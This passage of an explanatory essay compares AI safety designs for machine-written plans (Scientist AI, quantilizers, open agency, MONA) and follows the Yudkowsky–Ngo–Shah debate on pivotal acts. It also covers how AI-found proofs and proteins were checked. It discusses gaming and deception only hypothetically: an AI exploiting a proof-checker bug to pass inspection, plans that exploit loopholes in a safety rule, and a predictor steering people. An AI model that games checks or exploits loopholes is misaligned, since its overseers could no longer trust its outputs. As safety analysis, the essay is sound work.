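The theorem also doesn't cover planning, and the Predictor doesn't write the hospital's plan. In the design described in *AI Safety* (2026), separate software called the *scaffold* receives the goal and proposes actions, the Predictor estimates their benefits and harms, and partly independent checks surround both. The search therefore still happens in the scaffold. According to the 2025 proposal, asking a Scientist AI itself for plans could bring back dangerous instrumental subgoals, and a goal that conflicts with a safety rule might lead to plans that exploit loopholes in the rule. A strong search would tend to find the plans whose harm the Predictor underestimates, much as the robot arm's safety filter let through more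 unsafe choices when there were more candidates.

Small risks can also add up. The Predictor measures an answer's harm by how much the answer raises the log-odds of that harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. Suppose the limit for each answer is 0.25, and the hospital receives 20 answers that each add 0.2. Every answer passes, but if the effects add, the log-odds rise by 4, and a one-in-1,000 risk becomes about 5 percent. Bengio and colleagues say that any real use would also need a limit on the total.

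Other critics doubt that a predictor can stay neutral once people act on its answers. For example, nurses may leave a clinic if the predictor forecasts a shortage there and stay if it forecasts none, so either forecast could come true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) says that a predictor scored on what happens could choose whichever answer serves its goals, and proposes reporting a set of answers instead. Bengio and colleagues would train only on existing data and have the scaffold choose between such answers by published rules. This removes the reward for steering people, but someone still has to write the rules.

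*From AGI to ASI* (2026) objects more broadly that a system answering questions in a persistent world is an agent whose actions are text, though it has less control than most agents. If the hospital's staff always do what the forecast implies, the system has almost as much control as other agents.

Every automatic checker also has a limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any program that labels every possible agent safe or unsafe must mislabel at least one. The proof builds an agent that runs the checker on itself, then behaves dangerously if labeled safe and harmlessly if labeled unsafe. This is less serious than it sounds, because the error can always be on the cautious side. A checker that rejects everything, for example, errs on this agent only by rejecting something harmless. In mathematics, Lean similarly rejects every argument it can't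 verify, including some that are correct.

So far, the theory is much more developed than the system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for sorting facts from claims but gives no finished method. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. The 2025 proposal is to build early guardrails by adapting ordinary language models. These guardrails could be useful soon, but the argument for the Predictor's honesty wouldn't apply to them because the underlying models learned by imitating people.

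### What each design guarantees

A bound is useful to a hospital only if somebody can supply the numbers it requires, so for now Scientist AI belongs with the designs that remove one source of danger. Ngo's planner for hypothetical situations belongs there too, because it has no incentive to mislead an officer who isn't part of the problem it is solving. Designs can also be combined. For instance, a quantilizer could supply the proposals in an open agency, and its bound would still hold if people chose one proposal without changing it and counted every sample when calculating the bound.

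| What the design adds | Design | Score | Candidates | Approval in the score? | Can the output act by itself? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quantitative bound | Quantilizer, or choice among *k* samples | Any | Limited by *q* or *k* | Makes no difference | No | Harm at most 1/*q* or *k* times the base rate |
| A quantitative bound | Options fixed in advance | Predicted result | 32 for 5 decisions, 33 million for 25 | No | Only if an option switches on such a system | Harm at most the number of plans times their average harm |
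| Removes one source of danger | Open agency | Different for each role | Many | Not for critics or forecasters | Only within an approved stage | Critics and forecasters gain nothing from approval, unless systems cooperate |
| Removes one source of danger | MONA | Present reward plus approval in advance | Many, during training | Yes | Depends on the task | No reward for setting up later tricks |
| Removes one source of danger | Scientist AI | Fit to existing data | As many as the scaffold tries | No | Not if a person must approve it | No reward for steering people, and a bound that nobody can yet calculate |
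| Only a reader | Top five of a strong search | Predicted result | 10,000 or more | No, unless developers train on past choices | No | None |
| Only a reader | Rating predicted outcomes | Predicted human rating | Many | Yes | Yes, in the SmartVault | None without an honest reporter |

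## Whether plans safe enough to choose are strong enough to matter

Most designs that make machine-written plans safer also lose some good plans. A quantilizer rarely proposes a plan that people would almost never write, and a reviewer who rejects every step nobody understands will reject some of the best ideas. Yudkowsky believes that none of the remaining plans would be good enough for the problems that matter most.

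He said so in late 2021, when Rohin Shah was summarizing the conversation with Ngo for a newsletter. According to Shah's draft, Yudkowsky conceded that a system that only states plans "might be an improvement, but not a big one". Yudkowsky rejected even this in their published exchange. He replied that if the plans are powerful enough for humans to save the world with them, leaving the execution to people is no significant improvement. If they are too weak to have superhuman consequences, he said, they may be safe, but the AI is then "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning it changes the outcome no more than a rock would.

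### What a short plan could contain

Ngo had wondered about systems that output only a short, high-level description of a plan. Yudkowsky first answered with the joke program that tells Ngo to go and save the world. He then asked why, if people can follow the plan, it was so hard to think of that nobody had already written it. He argued that either the machine had to understand many complicated things to find the plan, and would be very dangerous if its aim was slightly off, or the plan couldn't save the world.

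Plans safe enough to choose may still be strong enough to matter, because a plan can be much easier to follow than to find. "Test compound 614,203" is three words long, and any chemist with the list could do it, but choosing that compound from a million might take more chemistry than anybody knows. A short plan also has less room for hidden harm. Nobody could check Yudkowsky's example of a powerful output, which is megabytes of instructions for tiny manipulators that place trillions of atoms. A 100-word plan takes about 600 bytes, so one megabyte could hold about 1,700 of them.

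People who follow a short plan have to work out the details, guided by their own knowledge and scruples. But the plan then can't achieve anything that depends on details they can't work out. Even a very short plan can be dangerous if it involves switching on another AI.

### The assumption of one decisive act

Yudkowsky meant "save the world" literally. In the earlier conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said that even in the best case, AGI would stay with only a few groups for three months to two years. After that, too many people would have code that destroys the world if somebody turns it up far enough. He concluded that somebody must use an early AGI to "flip the gameboard", which he calls a pivotal act. His standard example is building self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He uses this example only to show how powerful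 the act must be, and doesn't propose doing it.

The dilemma follows from this assumption. If such an act didn't require superhuman AI, people could do it now, and Yudkowsky knew of none they could do. Ngo suggested two milder acts. AI might help to monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China could work on a joint one without suspecting each other of racing in secret. Or it might produce evidence of the danger compelling enough to make leaders slow down. Yudkowsky thought the first was politically unrealistic, and asked why people weren't already doing it if it was possible. He classed the second as superhuman manipulation, "just about the worst domain to try to align". He seems to have dismissed it too quickly, since a demonstration that other laboratories can repeat may persuade people simply because it is true.

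Ngo objected that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". The framing does set a high standard, because an AI that stops 90 percent of the dangerous projects has still failed if any of the others can destroy the world.

Most goals aren't like that. Suppose the hospital's strongest plan would cut the median wait by 30 days: 12 from a better rota under the existing rules, 10 from evening clinics, and 8 from taking control of the region's booking systems. A chief operating officer who refuses the takeover still gets 22 of the 30 days, or 73 percent, while a rock would get none.

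Someone who rejects the assumption that one decisive act is needed can therefore trade some usefulness for safety, rather than having to choose between a dangerous plan and a useless one. Giving up usefulness can still be painful, especially if competitors won't do the same. Yudkowsky's worry also extends to ordinary business, since he thought profitable tasks were much more problematic than proving theorems.

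Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, defends the middle ground in an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that nobody needs to build an AI with values good enough to run the world. AIs of intermediate ability that follow instructions about as reliably as current ones could do a huge amount of useful work, including research on making their successors safe. No single plan would have to be decisive. He shares the book's alarm at relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power. But his argument is mainly about AIs that might go rogue, so it is less reassuring about plans that cause harm because the score left something out.

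### How much margin human execution adds

Shah agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact plans require a dangerous kind of reasoning. But he pointed out that a plan carried out by people can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to realize where it leads. An AI would need more intelligence to write such a plan than to cause extinction directly. He thought it "non-trivially probable" that restrictions such as having people carry out the plans would prevent extinction up to the level of intelligence that a pivotal act requires.

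Suppose we could place AI systems on a scale from 0 to 100. A system that acts by itself could cause extinction at 50, while one that depends on people to carry out its plans could do so only at 70. If a pivotal act takes a system at 60, then a system between 60 and 70 that relies on people is strong enough to plan the act but too weak to cause extinction. If it takes a system at 80, relying on people gives us more time but doesn't make the act safe. Nobody knows how to measure these levels, but Shah thought the first case had a reasonable chance of being true, and Yudkowsky in effect believed the second.

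The value of the margin also depends on how AI improves. Shah expected its reasoning to deepen gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. Developers can stop at 65 if systems improve one point at a time, but a ten-point range is almost useless if the next system jumps from 55 to 90.

Shah's margin doesn't help when people understand a dangerous plan and want to carry it out anyway. Ngo made this point when he corrected Shah's summary, saying that plenty of humans would be willing to use AI for things that could destroy the world.

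Yudkowsky suspected that optimists about AI get their optimism by staying vague. He thought they imagine an AI that provides recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, but one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. His warning is useful because the same example has to be both strong enough to matter and safe enough to choose.

Shah suggested, for example, that an AI could inspect a neural network and label its parts in terms people understand, or rewrite the network as readable code. It could also search for inputs that make another AI behave badly, which developers could then use in training. Yudkowsky had thought of similar projects, and guessed that about 5 percent of his ideas would work. But he expected better transparency mainly to provide stronger evidence that AI systems were planning to kill us, without providing a way to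 stop them. By this point, their disagreement had shifted from whether the AI's output was safe to use to how hard the remaining problem was.

### Ngo's nine tasks

In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, Ngo listed goals to find out where the danger begins. He thought the argument very likely failed for writing a Shakespeare-level poem, as it did for chess and the Riemann hypothesis. He conceded the argument for the galaxy and asked whether it held for five goals in between: founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, and solving the problem of aligning AI.

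Other commenters saw possible trouble even with the easier goals. An unlimited optimizer told to beat a grandmaster might drug the grandmaster. One reader wondered whether manipulating people into praising a poem would be easier than writing a great one, but doubted it. Another thought a program that only trades shares might build a billion-dollar company. This reader thought a company selling a real product against strong competition would need a dangerous AI, however, because outwitting competitors is close to outwitting people in general. Someone else proposed reaching a billion dollars by starting a modest software company and then causing hyperinflation.

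Ngo replied that he was asking about the first AI that can do each task, not an unlimited one. Humans took over the world before proving the Riemann hypothesis because our intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics. He hoped AI would have the opposite strengths, and so could do groundbreaking science while it was still comparatively bad at taking over.

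One commenter suggested that a task's danger depends on its difficulty and its isolation from the real world. They considered the Riemann hypothesis safe because it is hard but isolated, and a billion-dollar company dangerous. Another commenter explained that isolation helps in chess because programmers can fully describe the moves a program may consider, which excludes actions such as drugging the opponent. If this is right, even an extremely hard task can be safe when the search can try only harmless actions.

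### A proof that needs little trust

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is the best test of this idea so far. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certified it in about a day. They confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct and that the code compiles and validly proves exactly that statement. Nobody had to trust Claude, though experts still had to check that the formal statement, which is short, means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.

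Even a proof can carry some risk, because Lean files can contain programs that run when somebody compiles them. The final checks therefore used an exported copy of the proof that malicious code in the original files couldn't reach. This protected the result of the checks, but not necessarily the computers of the dozens of people who compiled the code.

The checking programs also have to be reliable. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs in 2026. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. That would be a small version of a siren world, since the false proof would win by passing inspection. Breitner had never seen an AI try this without being told to, but he built a checker, which the volunteers used in November, with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof.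 Nobody can offer a similar proof that a chief operating officer won't approve a bad plan.

The form of a proof matters more than its length. On the day Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean for a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis also appeared. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

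Lean also played a large part in work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its September solution fully in Lean. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced three related results that Lean had verified. He held back a fourth because Lean hadn't finished checking it, but a hospital can't delay its plan until a program has checked it.

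These proofs show that very strong search can produce something both safe to use and valuable, at least in mathematics. When people propose modest uses of AI, Yudkowsky often asks why they don't start doing the same thing now without it. In this case, the reason is length. A small program can check each step of the Riemann proof, but no one was going to write the proof by hand, since Williams reports that it is probably longer than all the Lean code humans have ever written.

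Yudkowsky had allowed for this in his conversation with Ngo, where he imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture. He said that if a proof could save the world, building a theorem-prover would immediately become the obvious line of research. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would stop people from building dangerous AI, and proving the Riemann hypothesis would not do so.

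The proof supports his side in one respect. He thought a narrow theorem-prover might be safe, but warned that systems trained on one hard task tend to become good at others, just as an AI that learns to drive red cars will be able to drive blue ones. Claude is a general-purpose language model, not a specialist in mathematics. AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis before taking over the world, as Ngo hoped, but this is little evidence of how safe the same system's plans for a hospital would be.

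### Proteins that somebody has to test

Protein design depends more on the real world, because somebody has to make a protein to find out whether it works. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that the company's models had designed using reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence that designs bound, or attached, to each of five target molecules.

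Even a low success rate would be acceptable here, because a failed design would waste only some laboratory time. If every design had an independent 11 percent chance of binding, testing 20 of them would give a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that works. (In practice, some targets are harder than others.) The researchers don't have to trust the model's reasoning, since the test shows whether a design binds.

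By Yudkowsky's standards, protein design is riskier than mathematics. He gave three reasons why science is harder to do safely than theorem-proving: people have to judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to plan experiments. At least the second reason applies to protein design.

He also thought proteins might reveal an important disagreement. He said that if designing microscopic factories took the same kind of thinking as predicting the shapes of proteins, people might be able to do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2, which predicts those shapes, but he didn't believe the two tasks took the same kind of thinking. OpenAI's models went beyond predicting shapes, but a protein that attaches to one target is still very far from a microscopic factory, so the result doesn't settle the question.

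The laboratory test also checks only whether the protein binds to its target. A protein that passes could still attach to something else in a patient's body or provoke an immune reaction. And the test can't show what the person who chose the target intends to do with the protein.

### Companies, medicine and policy

People could check the proofs and the proteins before relying on them, and failed attempts did little damage. Most other plans are harder to check in advance, and failed attempts at them can do more damage.

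| Output | How people check it | Cost of a failure | Attempts they can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof checker | Computing time | Millions |
| Protein that binds to a target | A laboratory test | Laboratory time | Hundreds |
| New drug | Trials in animals and then people | Possible injury to volunteers | A few |
| Hospital plan | A year of results | Missed care | One or two |
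| National policy | Years of disputed results | Harm to much of the population | Often only one |

A laboratory can test a batch of proteins at once and throw away the failures. If 11 percent of hospital plans worked, a hospital that tried one plan a year would need nine years on average to find one that did, and its patients would be subjected to about eight failed plans first.

Drugs come closest to the protein example, because regulators already require small trials before many people can take a new one. Those trials protect patients whether a person or a machine designed the drug. But they also limit how much time a better design system can save. If a new drug takes ten years to develop and eight go to trials, a system that designs it instantly saves only two years. Someone impatient for a cure might want to shorten the trials, which would remove much of the protection.

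A plan for a company usually combines parts that are easy to test with parts that are hard to test. Programmers can test the company's software automatically, and a shop can try a new price in one town. A scheme for driving a competitor out of business is harder to test because the competitor will react to the first attempt. The competitor's staff also have no say in approving the plan.

Policies are even harder to test. A government can start in one region, but some effects appear only when a policy covers everyone. For example, giving every resident of one town a basic income won't show how a national scheme would affect prices. People also change their behavior to benefit from a policy or avoid it, so a successful trial may be a poor guide to what happens ten years later.

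People can avoid some of these problems by asking for a different kind of output. Instead of a plan to halve waiting times, the hospital could ask for the best rota under fixed rules, which is a closed problem rather like chess. It could also ask for twenty small changes that a single clinic can try for two weeks and then reverse. In the invented example, the rota and the evening clinics provided 22 of the 30 days. Nobody knows the share for real goals, but it is probably large when progress comes from many separate improvements and small for a goal like deterring a war, which nobody can try out on a small scale first.
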